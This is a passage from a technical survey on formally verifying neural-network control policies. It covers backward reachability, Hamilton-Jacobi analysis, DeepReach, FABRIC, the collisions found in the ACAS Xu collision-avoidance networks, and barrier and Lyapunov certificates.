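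CORA verified the robust controller about 180 times faster than the standard one. CROWN-Reach needed 25 pieces for the robust controller instead of 640, and JuliaReach could verify only the robust one. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the standard controller was also safe from every allowed starting state, so in this case the training made safety easier to prove without making the policy safer.

Shen and Chou build the reachable-set calculation into training. Their method adds a penalty for large sets to the usual training objective and gradually increases the time span and the size of the disturbances. They used the resulting models to plan the motion of a quadrotor and of a robot pushing a T-shaped object, including on real hardware.

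Training for verifiability can reduce performance. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained for provable robustness on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs on which ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy. One classifier, trained to tolerate changes of about 3% in every pixel's brightness, classified only 57% of the unaltered images correctly and was provably robust on 35%. Control policies have far fewer inputs, so they may lose less performance, but the navigation benchmark does not measure this loss.

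### What each result means for the untested region

A "verified" result covers the whole untested region for the stated starting set, disturbances and time span, including states that random testing would reach once in a billion runs and states that only an opponent with perfect timing could cause.

But the result applies only under those conditions. For example, if the evaluator leaves out the brake delay, a tool can correctly verify the always-braking car. The proof is also about a mathematical model, which may differ from the real machine.

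"Falsified" means that at least one allowed starting state leads to a failure in the model. It doesn't show how likely that failure is or whether there are others. For example, the airplane controller fails from the most extreme corner of its starting set, but that doesn't show whether it also fails from the middle.

As Xie and Alanwar point out, an "unknown" result gives no information about whether the system is safe. But if the tool has split the starting set, the pieces it verified remain verified, and the evaluator can concentrate simulations, directed searches and finer splitting on the rest.

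## What is gained by working backwards from failure?

Working backwards from a failure shows which states can lead to it, so the evaluator can concentrate on them. It also separates failures that a better policy would have avoided from those that no policy could prevent. The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Accurate calculations are practical for up to about five state variables, and methods for larger systems produce sets of states that are too large or guarantees that are only statistical.

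### Three zones in front of the obstacle

The *backward reachable set* of a failure contains every state from which the closed loop can reach that failure. The always-braking car needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, so at that speed its backward reachable set for a collision contains every distance below 50 m.

If the tyres allowed braking at 5 m/s², stopping from 20 m/s would take only 40 m. The table shows what happens at 20 m/s once the brakes respond.

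| Distance to the obstacle | Policy (4 m/s²) | Best possible braking (5 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 m | Stops | Stops |
| 40 to 50 m | Collides | Stops |
| Less than 40 m | Collides | Collides |

The policy itself causes the failures that start between 40 and 50 m from the obstacle, including the one from the state that every test missed, 45 m away at 20 m/s. From there, the policy slows the car to 14.1 m/s by the time it is 20 m from the obstacle, when even the best braking would barely stop it in time. At any point in the preceding second and a half, switching to braking at 5 m/s² would have comfortably prevented the collision.

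A backward reachable set can also contain states that the car never enters. At 20 m/s, the car is never closer than 45 m, even after the longest delay, so the states worth testing after a delay are between 45 and 50 m.

If the full delay is still to come, the car covers another 15 m before it slows, and the limits of 40 and 50 m become 55 and 65 m. The allowed starts begin at 60 m, so a policy that braked at 5 m/s² would be safe starting from any of them.

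### A game between control and disturbance

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes such sets for nonlinear plants. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a game between two players. In the paper's example, two aircraft must stay at least five miles apart. The first player flies one aircraft and tries to keep that distance, while the second flies the other and tries to get closer. If there is no real opponent, the second player chooses the disturbances, such as wind. The second player can react to the first player's current command but cannot foresee later ones.

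The calculation uses the *signed distance* l(x), which is the distance from state x to the boundary of the set of failures, with a minus sign if x is itself a failure. As in falsification, a run's score is the lowest signed distance along it. The *value function* V(x, t) is the score if both players do their best from state x at time t until a time limit T. If V is zero or negative, the second player can force a failure, so x belongs to the backward reachable set.

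Nobody has to try every possible run, because V can be computed backwards in time. At the time limit, V equals l. At each earlier step,

V(x, t) = min{ l(x), max over u, min over d of V(f(x, u, d), t+1) }

where u is the first player's command and d is the disturbance. Taking the lower of the two terms ensures that a run which enters a failure and leaves it again still counts as a failure.

In continuous time, f gives the rate at which the state changes, and the recursion becomes a differential equation:

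min{ ∂V/∂t + max over u, min over d of ∇V·f(x, u, d), l(x) − V } = 0

∇V is the gradient of V, its rate of change with respect to each state variable. Where the first term is zero, V stays constant along the run if both players act optimally.

The car example can be checked by hand. With no delay and enough time to stop, V = s − v²/10. The distance falls at rate v and the speed at rate b, so V changes at the rate −v + bv/5. The first player maximises this rate by braking as hard as the tyres allow. With b = 5 the rate is zero, as the equation requires.

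So the equation gives the best command as well as the set. Engineers use this command in a *safety filter*, which lets the normal controller run until the state reaches the edge of the backward reachable set, then overrides the controller.

### Plugging in a fixed policy

When the evaluator plugs in a fixed policy, the first player has nothing left to choose. The maximum over u disappears, and the policy's command takes the place of u:

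max over u, min over d of ∇V·f(x, u, d) becomes min over d of ∇V·f(x, π(x), d)

For the always-braking car, b is now 4 and V = s − v²/8. At 45 m and 20 m/s, V is −5 m under this policy but +5 m under the best possible control. The positive value proves that the situation was solvable, whereas the fuzzing studies could only look for evidence of this by trying other policies.

### The cost of a grid

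Standard tools calculate V at each point of a grid covering the state space. With 100 points per variable, four variables need 10⁸ points and the 12 variables of a drone need 10²⁴. At four bytes per point, the first grid takes 400 megabytes and the second takes four trillion terabytes. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) puts the practical limit at about five variables. Attempts at seven variables used very coarse grids, and numerical errors built up quickly.

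Splitting a large problem into smaller ones can hide failures. Bansal and Tomlin studied two vehicles trying to escape a pursuer. A common shortcut analyses the three in pairs, but from some positions it counts as safe, the pursuer can force the escaping vehicles to collide with each other.

### Learning the value function

DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and outputs an estimate of V. Nobody knows the correct values in advance, so training uses the equation. In each round, the program picks about 65,000 random states, measures how much the network's output violates the equation, and adjusts the network to reduce the violation. Training starts at the time limit, where V equals l, and gradually moves to earlier times.

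The network uses sine functions instead of ReLUs because the equation depends on the slopes of V. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so its slope jumps from one piece to the next. In Bansal and Tomlin's tests, ReLU networks failed to learn the right function.

DeepReach misclassified 0.43% of the volume in a three-variable pursuit problem with a known solution. Training took 16 hours for that problem, 20 hours for the nine-variable problem with three vehicles, and 25 hours for a ten-variable problem in which two cars pass a stranded vehicle. A grid with 100 points per variable would need a million points for three variables and 10²⁰ for ten.

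These savings mean giving up the guarantee. *ConDR* (2026) points out that DeepReach's training penalises errors in both directions equally, so the network can classify unsafe states as safe. According to *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), DeepReach still has difficulty with high-dimensional systems that have complex dynamics and constraints.

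Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, measure these errors by sampling. They draw N random states from the set that the network classifies as safe, run the learned controller from each, and count the failures, k. With confidence 1 − β, the unsafe share of the set is then at most ε, where

Σ C(N, i)·εⁱ·(1 − ε)^(N−i) = β, summed over i from 0 to k

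Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. If no run fails, the formula reduces to (1 − ε)^N = β, which gives the rule of three when β is 5%.

Lin and Bansal applied this to three cars that must avoid one another, a problem with nine state variables. They found 731 failures in 3,684,118 runs, so with 90% confidence at least 99.979% of the claimed safe set is safe. A set with no failures in the sample would have covered 56% of the state space instead of 81%.

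Like other statistical guarantees about a share of the states, this one does not show where the unsafe 0.021% lies. The cars in this example face no disturbance, so a single run shows whether the controller fails from a given state. With an opponent, one successful run would not show that the state is safe. Lin and Bansal leave that case to future work.

### Why networks are hard to run backwards

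A grid method only has to run the policy forwards, once at each grid point. Tools that compute with whole sets avoid the grid, but to work backwards they have to find every state from which the network's command leads to a given target.

Many states can lead to the same later state. If the earlier plant x′ = x + u now uses the policy u = −ReLU(x), every positive state goes to zero in one step, so nobody can tell from the result where the system started. When the policy is a large network, the states that lead to one target may form many separate regions.

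A backward calculation also begins with less information. A forward calculation starts from a small set of states, on which many ReLUs are clearly on or off. In a backward calculation, the previous state could be anywhere in the operating range, so many more ReLUs could be either on or off and the bounds are loose. Rounding the policy's inputs to a finite list of values, as Bak and Tran did for their aircraft system, avoids some of this difficulty.

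Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, tighten the loose bounds by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible previous states. For the earlier one-neuron policy, u = −0.5·ReLU(x), suppose the target is [0.5, 1] and the previous state could be anywhere from −10 to 10. Enclosing the ReLU between straight lines over this range narrows the possible previous states to [1, 4.67]. On that smaller range the ReLU equals x, so a second round gives the exact answer, [1, 2].

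FABRIC does the same with several variables. For each variable, an optimisation program finds the lowest and highest values from which the next state could lie in the target. These limits form a box, which becomes the range for the next round. The process stops after ten rounds, or sooner if a round barely shrinks the box.

For failures, the box has to contain every state that *may* lead to one, so a box that is too large is still sound. For goals, the box can contain only states that *must* lead to the goal whatever the disturbance, so it can be too small but not too large. FABRIC finds candidates for these smaller boxes mainly by sampling, then proves each one with a forward calculation.

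FABRIC's boxes for failures were much smaller than those of an earlier tool, HyBReach-MILP. In an aircraft orientation task with six state variables, HyBReach-MILP's box after five backward steps filled 63% of the operating range, while FABRIC's filled 0.02%. FABRIC's boxes were also more than 40 times smaller for a unicycle model with four variables, and about 3.5 times smaller for a cart with four variables.

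### Meeting in the middle

FABRIC calculates the first part of the motion forwards and the last part backwards. If none of the forward sets contains a failure, and the last of them does not overlap any of the sets calculated backwards from failure, the system cannot fail within the time limit. Proving that the system reaches its goal requires the last forward set to lie entirely inside the backward set of the goal.

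Akinwande and colleagues compared this with forward analysis alone, using three network sizes per task. The table gives the times in seconds for the largest networks.

| Task | Forward + backward steps | Forward analysis alone, both proofs | FABRIC, avoids failure | FABRIC, reaches goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 15 + 5 | 3.3 | 8.9 | 16.7 |
| Unicycle | 47 + 3 | 2,928 | 409 | 385 |
| Aircraft orientation | 8 + 2 | 7,223 | 4,182 | 10,659 |

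Forward analysis gives both proofs in a single run, so its time should be compared with the sum of FABRIC's two times. By that measure, FABRIC was 3.7 times faster on the unicycle, but took about twice as long on the aircraft and eight times as long on the cart. An evaluator who only needs to rule out failures would also save time on the aircraft. The unicycle proof still starts from the same tiny set as in ARCH-COMP.

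### When the policy acts on an estimate

A real policy usually acts on an estimate of the state. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, treat the error in this estimate, e, as another choice for the opponent. The policy receives x + e, and the game becomes

min over d and e of ∇V·f(x, π(x + e), d)

Finding the worst e exactly is hard with a neural network, so their method, RoVer-CoRe, uses α,β-CROWN to bound the commands the network could give for any allowed error, and lets the opponent pick any command within those bounds. The resulting set may be too large, but the bounds include every command the network could give.

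In their first test, an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s had to stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline for 20 seconds. A network estimated its position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula turned the estimates into steering. The team measured the network's errors on simulated images and asked what share of them the steering could tolerate. The aircraft stayed on the runway as long as the network's errors remained within limits that covered 99.68% of those observed. With limits that covered 99.7%, the original steering was unsafe, but other settings of the same formula were safe.

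The proof applies only if every error during the run stays within the limits. With 99.68% coverage, the chance of that over 20 seconds would be only about 53% if the camera took ten images a second and the errors were independent. An error outside the limits would not necessarily push the aircraft off the runway.

In the second test, a lunar rover drove among obstacles at 1 m/s with its lights off, so its position error could grow by 0.1 m per second along each axis. The grid had 100 points along each of its four dimensions (three state variables and time), or 10⁸ points in all. For a neural-network policy, bounding the commands took about 30 minutes and solving for V took about 20 seconds.

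Lin and colleagues also ran 10,000 rollouts with random errors from each grid state for the conventional controller that this network had learned to imitate. The rollouts missed many of the unsafe states that the backward calculation found. More sampling would probably not have helped much, because the estimates had already settled after a tenth of the runs. The team then used the backward sets to work out how long the rover could safely drive in the dark before switching on its lights.

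In a simpler rover problem with one obstacle, the set-based tool NNV produced backward sets 1.9 times as large as RoVer-CoRe's over half a second and 3.2 times as large over 2.5 seconds. The growing gap is consistent with how errors build up when a tool encloses each step's result in a new box. But RoVer-CoRe's grid limits it to systems with few state variables.

A safety filter needs a different approach, because it has to choose a command without knowing the true state. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) adds the estimator's current uncertainty to the state. A car with three state variables then needs nine, three for the estimates and six for their uncertainty, so the paper uses DeepReach instead of a grid.

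They drove this simulated car towards an obstacle 2,000 times. The car collided in 61% of runs with an ordinary Hamilton-Jacobi filter that treated the estimate as exact, and in none with the new filter. Adding a large fixed safety margin to the ordinary filter also prevented every collision, but it then intervened in 49% of time steps, compared with 29% for the new one. With a simulated quadrotor, the ordinary filter's collision rate was 71%, and the new filter's was 1.6% or zero, depending on how cautiously it was set.

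The more cautious setting guarantees that at any one moment the system avoids failure with a probability of at least 98.9%. This guarantee assumes that the estimator's uncertainty estimates are correct and that V is exact, although DeepReach only approximates V. It also doesn't cover a whole run, during which the risk can accumulate. In a pursuit problem with deliberately noisy sensors, the new filter intervened in 91% to 100% of runs, and up to 2.5% of runs still ended in a collision.

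## What did exhaustive analysis find in an aircraft collision-avoidance policy?

Exhaustive analysis found mid-air collisions, usually in under a minute, in a set of neural networks that researchers had been verifying for years. The collisions happen even with perfect sensors and an intruder that flies in a straight line. In one of them, the aircraft would have missed each other if the system had done nothing. The same analysis proved a slightly altered version of the system safe, but only for aircraft flying at 1,000 ft/s or more.

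### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System for unmanned aircraft, advises an aircraft which way to turn when another aircraft, the *intruder*, comes near. Its designers used dynamic programming to score every advisory in every situation on a grid, and stored the scores in a table. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues report in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance* that the grid has 120 million points, with five scores each. The table takes up about 2 GB, which may be too much for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce an early version of it in about 5 MB.

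The system uses seven inputs, which it updates once a second:

- the distance to the intruder, the direction in which it lies, and its heading relative to the own aircraft;
- the speeds of both aircraft;
- the time until they lose vertical separation;
- the previous advisory.

The last two inputs select one of 45 networks, one for each combination of nine time values and five previous advisories. The selected network uses the other five inputs to calculate a score for each advisory: "clear of conflict" (no turn), a weak left or right turn at 1.5° per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3° per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

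Each network has only 300 ReLUs, which made the set a popular test for verification tools. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) describes the ten properties that are usually checked. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, for a total of 186 checks, all open-loop. Researchers still use these properties. For example, *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) estimates how likely the networks are to violate the second property, which forbids "clear of conflict" in certain situations.

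### Searching backwards from every collision

Bak and Tran wanted to check the closed loop under all its operating conditions. They defined a collision as the aircraft coming within 500 ft of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. Neural networks are hard to run backwards, so their method runs the aircraft's motion backwards and the networks forwards.

1. **Round the state.** Before a network runs, the program rounds positions to steps of 500 ft, speeds to steps of 100 ft/s and headings to steps of 1.5°. The aircraft still move continuously, but each network now receives one of a finite number of inputs, so it behaves like a lookup table.
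2. **Divide the collision states into cells.** Only relative positions matter, so the intruder can always be at the origin, flying east. Four squares cover the possible positions of the own aircraft. With 11 ranges for its speed, 12 for the intruder's speed, 240 headings, five previous advisories and two vertical cases (level flight, or a shrinking gap in altitude), this makes 1,267,200 cells.
3. **Go back one second.** Each cell specifies the advisory during the last second, and therefore the turn rate. At a known turn rate the motion is linear and reversible, so the program can compute exactly which states lead to the cell.
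4. **Run the networks.** The program runs the networks on every rounded state that overlaps this earlier set. If the cell assumes a strong right turn, for example, it keeps only the states in which a network advises a strong right turn. It tries all five networks that could have been in use, one for each advisory that might have come before.
5. **Repeat or stop.** The program goes back another second from the states it kept. If it arrives at a distance of more than 60,760 ft (ten nautical miles), where encounters begin, the rounded system can collide. If no states remain, no encounter can end in that cell.

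A collision in the rounded system might be an effect of the rounding, so the program picks a starting state from the middle of the set it found and replays the encounter with the original networks. If the aircraft no longer collide, it halves one of the rounding steps and searches again. Bak and Tran proved that this process eventually ends, either with a collision in the original system or with a proof that the rounded one is safe. In the worst case, it ends only when the steps are as fine as the computer's number format.

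The analysis used idealized flying conditions. The sensors are perfect, the own aircraft turns immediately and at exactly the advised rate, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder never turns. A proof of safety would hold only under these assumptions, but they are little excuse for a collision, because an intruder that flies straight is one of the easiest for the system to handle.

### The collisions

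The first search covered speeds from 100 to 1,200 ft/s for the own aircraft and from 0 to 1,200 ft/s for the intruder. On a server with 128 virtual processors, the search usually took less than a minute to find a collision that also occurred in the original system.

In the most worrying case, the own aircraft is flying at 114 ft/s (78 mph) and the intruder is approaching from behind at 1,100 ft/s, close to the speed of sound. The published starting state implies that the two would pass more than 4,000 ft apart if neither turned. But after seven seconds the system advises the own aircraft to turn right, and it keeps the aircraft turning for most of a minute, through almost 90°, until the two are 254 ft apart.

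Evaluators often judge a collision-avoidance system by simulating many encounters with and without it and comparing the number of near-collisions. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

In another case, the system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the own aircraft was flying at only 140 ft/s and the two still collided. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might help. A better policy could also have prevented this collision at the existing range, since the own aircraft had time to fly almost 8,000 ft before the intruder arrived and needed to be only 500 ft away from it.

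A third collision took 159 seconds to develop, with the intruder flying at only 390 ft/s. About 17 seconds before the collision, the network's advice switched from weak left to strong right, just as the direction to the intruder passed from −180° to 180°. Both angles are directly behind the aircraft, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, suggest giving similar networks the sine and cosine of each angle, which don't jump.

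### What 300 million random flights missed

The networks' developers had tested them in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of that size for each of the two vertical cases, drawing starting states uniformly from the operating range.

| | Random simulation | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per batch, level flight | 17.07 | – |
| Average collisions per batch, shrinking altitude gap | 0.07 | – |
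| Highest own speed in a collision, level flight | 452.3 ft/s | 881.6 ft/s |
| Highest own speed in a collision, shrinking altitude gap | 343.0 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |
| Lowest intruder speed in a collision, level flight | 927.6 ft/s | 390.1 ft/s |

With a shrinking altitude gap, a single batch would have had about a 93% chance of containing no collisions. In that case, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of two collisions per million encounters. The true rate, about one in 20 million, was below that limit, but the system was still unsafe.

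Random simulation was also misleading about where the failures are. In the level-flight collisions it found, the own aircraft averaged 133 ft/s and the intruder 998 ft/s. (Bak and Tran write at one point that the intruder was slow and the own aircraft fast, but their figures show the opposite.) An evaluator with only these results might have concluded that a minimum own speed of 500 ft/s would prevent collisions, but the backward search found collisions at almost twice that speed.

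The 964.1 ft/s collision was marginal, with the aircraft 498.5 ft apart, just inside the 500 ft limit. Bak and Tran also tested only one other way of finding collisions, random simulation. A directed search that scored each simulation by the smallest distance between the aircraft might have found more of the extreme cases.

None of these figures is an accident rate, because real encounters are not spread evenly over all speeds. A drone flying at 90 mph, for example, will seldom meet an aircraft near the speed of sound. Real intruders do turn, however. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) ran a million level-flight simulations for each of several intruder manoeuvres. About eight in the million ended in a collision when the intruder flew straight, compared with roughly 410 to 600 when it turned at a constant rate.

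### The speeds at which the rounded system is safe

Most of the collisions involved a slow own aircraft, so Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for fast ones. They succeeded for own speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s, using finer steps of 250 ft and 50 ft/s. The proof covered 3.7 million cells and took about 32 minutes. Between 950 and 1,000 ft/s the rounded system was unsafe, and further refinement led them to the 964.1 ft/s collision in the original networks.

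The proof covers every intruder speed in the operating range and every direction of approach, but it has little practical value. A speed of 1,000 ft/s is about 680 mph, faster than an airliner cruises. The proof also applies only to the system that rounds its inputs. The original networks may give different advice between grid points, so aircraft following that advice could still collide at these speeds.

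The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 1,200 ft/s each get 2,400 ft closer in that time, so one could pass through the 1,000 ft wide danger zone between two checks. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the sets at the start would extend the analysis to continuous time. The collisions they found are unaffected by this limitation because they occur at the times checked.

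### Why earlier analyses had not found the collisions

A few teams had already analysed such systems in closed loop, working forwards from the starting states. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) built a simplified open-source system called Horizontal CAS in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. It uses 40 networks with half as many neurons per layer as the originals, and fixes the speeds at 200 ft/s for the own aircraft and 185 ft/s for the intruder.

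The analysis divided the possible positions and headings into 74.1 million cells. For each cell, a verification tool worked out every advisory the networks could give there, which took 14.8 billion queries and 227 CPU-hours. The analysis then marked every cell the aircraft could enter a second later and repeated this step until the set of marked cells stopped changing. The aircraft always stayed at least 1,046 ft apart, and because the set had stopped changing, the proof holds for any length of time.

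The proof depended heavily on its assumptions. It required almost exact turn rates, and with slightly more variation the computed sets included a possible collision. When the networks were retrained to give warnings more readily, the proof held with deviations of 0.2° per second. It failed when both aircraft flew at the same speed. It also failed with position errors of up to 5%, because in many cells the networks could advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, and the aircraft might keep switching between them. These failed proofs count as "unknown" results, not as collisions.

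*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) analysed the original networks in level flight, with the intruder appearing 8,000 ft away. The analysis proved 90.3% of the starting states safe after 12 days of computing. The figure was about 75% when the intruder approached from the front left or front right. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues later used star sets to prove safety in ten level-flight encounters, seven of them with the intruder approaching from the side, but did not try to cover all possible encounters.

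| Analysis | Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and Kochenderfer | 200 | 185 | Safe |
| Clavière and colleagues | 700 | 600 | 90.3% of starts safe, the rest unknown |
| Manzanas Lopez and colleagues | Fixed for each encounter | Fixed for each encounter | Ten encounters safe |
| Bak and Tran | 100 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | Collisions |

The results are consistent. In the first two analyses, the own aircraft was faster than the intruder. In all four collisions that Bak and Tran describe in detail, the intruder was faster. Fixing the speeds made the earlier proofs possible but excluded the conditions in which these collisions happen.

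Bak and Tran also ran their method on the larger original networks at the speeds Julian and Kochenderfer used. It proved the rounded system safe in 60.6 seconds, or at most about two CPU-hours on their server. That is roughly a hundredth of the computing time of the earlier proof, but the earlier proof covers networks that do not round their inputs. Like other grid-based methods, Bak and Tran's is practical only for systems with few inputs.

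### Repairing the networks

One way to repair a network is to retrain it on the inputs for which it gives bad advice. *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021) computes the set of unsafe outputs a network can produce and uses it to guide the retraining. This corrects violations of open-loop properties but does not by itself make the closed loop safe.

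Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, correct the network's errors without changing the network. They run the network at every point of the original table's grid and store the correct advisory wherever the network gets it wrong. In flight, the system rounds the current state to the nearest grid point and uses the stored correction if there is one, or the network's advisory otherwise. For an open-source version of Horizontal CAS, the networks were right at 99.65% of the grid points, and the networks and corrections together took up only 4.76 MB.

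This design removes one of the main weaknesses of Bak and Tran's proof. If the aircraft's own software rounds the state, a proof about the rounded system applies to the software used in flight. Bak and Tran suggested that rounding could make certification easier, though the advice would be slightly worse. However, the rounding in this version is coarse, with only 41 values for each angle, or about one every 9°.

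Christensen and colleagues guarantee that their system gives the same advice as the table at every grid point, but not that the aircraft will avoid a collision. If the table gives bad advice somewhere, their system will repeat it. Bak and Tran did not run their search on the original table, so some of the advice that led to the collisions they found may have come from the table and not from the compression.

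The published ACAS Xu standard also covers far more than any of these prototypes. Christensen and colleagues' version fixes both aircraft at 200 ft/s, while the standard allows speeds of up to 600 knots, or about 1,000 ft/s. They estimate that a grid for the full standard would need about 1.2 billion points per network, compared with 53,792 in theirs.

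## Can a proof cover unlimited running time?

A proof can cover unlimited running time if someone finds a set of states that contains every allowed starting state and no failure states, and shows that the closed loop never leaves it. Showing this only requires checking a single step from every state in the set. Finding such a set and completing the check are both hard. In tests from 2025, the check took about four seconds for a pendulum but more than two days for a drone with six state variables.

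### Why one step can be enough

Forward reachability analysis usually stops at a time limit. For example, Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, compute the states that a simulated drone can enter in its first five seconds. The result doesn't cover any later time. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, object to such limits because a car's cruise control has to be safe however long the trip lasts.

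A proof can cover unlimited running time by using an *invariant set*. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (Song, Wang and Yang, 2026) defines this as a set in which every run that starts inside stays inside forever. To prove that a set is invariant, it is enough to show that one step from any state in the set ends in the set, because the same argument then applies to every later step.

For the one-neuron system x′ = x + u, with u = −0.5·ReLU(x), checking a single step is enough to cover unlimited running time. Every state in [0, 2] halves at each step, so the next state lies in [0, 1]. Because [0, 1] is inside [0, 2], a state that starts in [0, 2] never leaves it. The check must account for how u depends on x. Interval arithmetic ignores that dependence and gives [−1, 2] for the same step, which is too wide to prove that x stays in [0, 2], and its bounds become too loose to be useful within four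 steps.

Julian and Kochenderfer's aircraft proof also rested on an invariant set.

### Barrier certificates

With more variables, listing the states cell by cell soon becomes impractical. A *barrier certificate* instead describes the set with a function h, which is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside it. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, give three conditions, shown here with the signs reversed:

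1. h(x) ≥ 0 at every allowed start.
2. h(x) < 0 at every failure.
3. h(next state) ≥ λ·h(x) at every state x that is not a failure, for some constant λ between 0 and 1.

If h is zero or positive now, the third condition keeps it that way at the next step, and the second condition then rules out a failure. The constant λ limits how fast h can fall. With λ = 0.9, h can lose at most a tenth of its value per step and never drops below zero. With λ = 1, h cannot fall.

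For the always-braking car without a delay, h = s − v²/8 works, the same function that the backward analysis gave.

- **Starts:** the lowest value is at 60 m and 20 m/s, where h is 10 m.
- **Failures:** a car that reaches the obstacle while still moving has s ≤ 0 and v > 0, so h is negative.
- **Steps:** in one time step, s changes by −vΔ + 2Δ². The term v²/8 changes by ((v − 4Δ)² − v²)/8, which is also −vΔ + 2Δ². So h stays constant, and the third condition holds with λ = 1.

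A car that starts with h at or above zero therefore never hits the obstacle. At 45 m and 20 m/s, h is −5 m, so the certificate does not cover that state.

A brake delay invalidates the proof because h falls until the brakes respond. Adding the remaining delay τ to the state gives a new candidate, the earlier robustness score h = s − vτ − v²/8, which stays constant during the delay too. But this candidate is negative for the hardest allowed start with the full delay, so the condition on starts fails. If every start were at least 65 m away, all three conditions would hold for every delay up to 0.75 s.

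### Safety and convergence

A system with a barrier certificate may keep moving within the safe set forever. A *Lyapunov function*, V, shows that the system settles at a target state. V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step, much as a swinging pendulum loses energy to friction. In the one-neuron system, V = x meets these conditions on [0, 2] because x halves at each step.

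A drone that has to return to a hover needs a Lyapunov function, but the braking car doesn't, since it may stop anywhere short of the obstacle. The starting states from which a system converges make up its *region of attraction*. A Lyapunov function can also rule out failures, because V only falls, so the states with V below some limit form an invariant set, provided that the whole set lies within the region where the evaluator checked the conditions.

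### Training a network as a certificate

A formula such as s − v²/8 is easy to find for a braking car, but finding one for a neural policy is seldom easy. Developers can instead train a second network to act as the certificate. According to *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025), the training objective penalises this second network for violating the certificate conditions at sample states.

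Good results at the sampled states are not enough, because a run could cross the barrier between them. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a policy and a Lyapunov function together for a cart balancing a pole. After the first stage of training, the simulated runs always converged to the target, but a search for states that violated the Lyapunov conditions found some every time.

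Developers remove such violations with *counterexample-guided training*:

1. Train the candidate certificate, and often the policy too, on sample states.
2. Search for a state that violates a condition.
3. Add points near that state to the training data, as *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) does, and train again.
4. Stop when a verifier proves that no violation remains.

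A quick search can replace the verifier in the early rounds, but not in the last one. The loop needs a good starting point. When Li and colleagues skipped the first stage and used only the loop, training failed because new counterexamples accumulated faster than the loop could eliminate them.

A violation shows only that the candidate is wrong. Suppose the candidate for the braking car is h = s − 50. It meets the conditions on starts and failures, but h is zero at 50 m and 10 m/s, and the next step makes it negative. The candidate fails, although a car in that state stops 37.5 m short of the obstacle.

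Training can instead include the verifier's bounds in its objective, so that the network learns to satisfy the conditions over whole boxes of states. In their 2026 tutorial on α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues report that, for a two-dimensional drone, the result of this training was five times faster to verify than the result of counterexample-guided training. With the method in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026), the certificate is valid once training converges, so it needs no separate check. The paper's comparison of architectures used networks with at most ten neurons per layer.

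### How large a system can be checked?

The table shows verification times from the 2025 experiments by Li and colleagues, whose method the tutorial teaches. Earlier work relied on dReal, a general-purpose solver.

| System | State variables | α,β-CROWN | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, stronger motor | 2 | 3.6 s | 1,480 s |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 3.9 s | 39,265 s |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 76,443 s (21 hours) | No result |
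| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 209,504 s (58 hours), invariance only | Not reported |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | No proof | Not reported |

For the six-variable drone, the check covered only a thin band around the edge of the set, where V lies between 0.2 and 0.20001. This proves that the drone never leaves the set, but not that it converges.

For the 12-variable drone, more than a million simulated runs all converged, but longer searches often found states that violated the Lyapunov conditions. The simulated runs put an upper bound on the failure rate for starting states sampled the same way, but they do not prove that the set is invariant.

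The rise is steep partly because these systems move in continuous time, so the verifier has to bound a product of V's gradient and the plant's motion, and linear bounds on products are loose. The drone benchmark in the 2026 verification competition makes the problem easier by replacing the physics with a small ReLU network, so the proofs apply to that network rather than to the drone itself. According to Ladner and colleagues, each query covers a random ring of states between two values of V.

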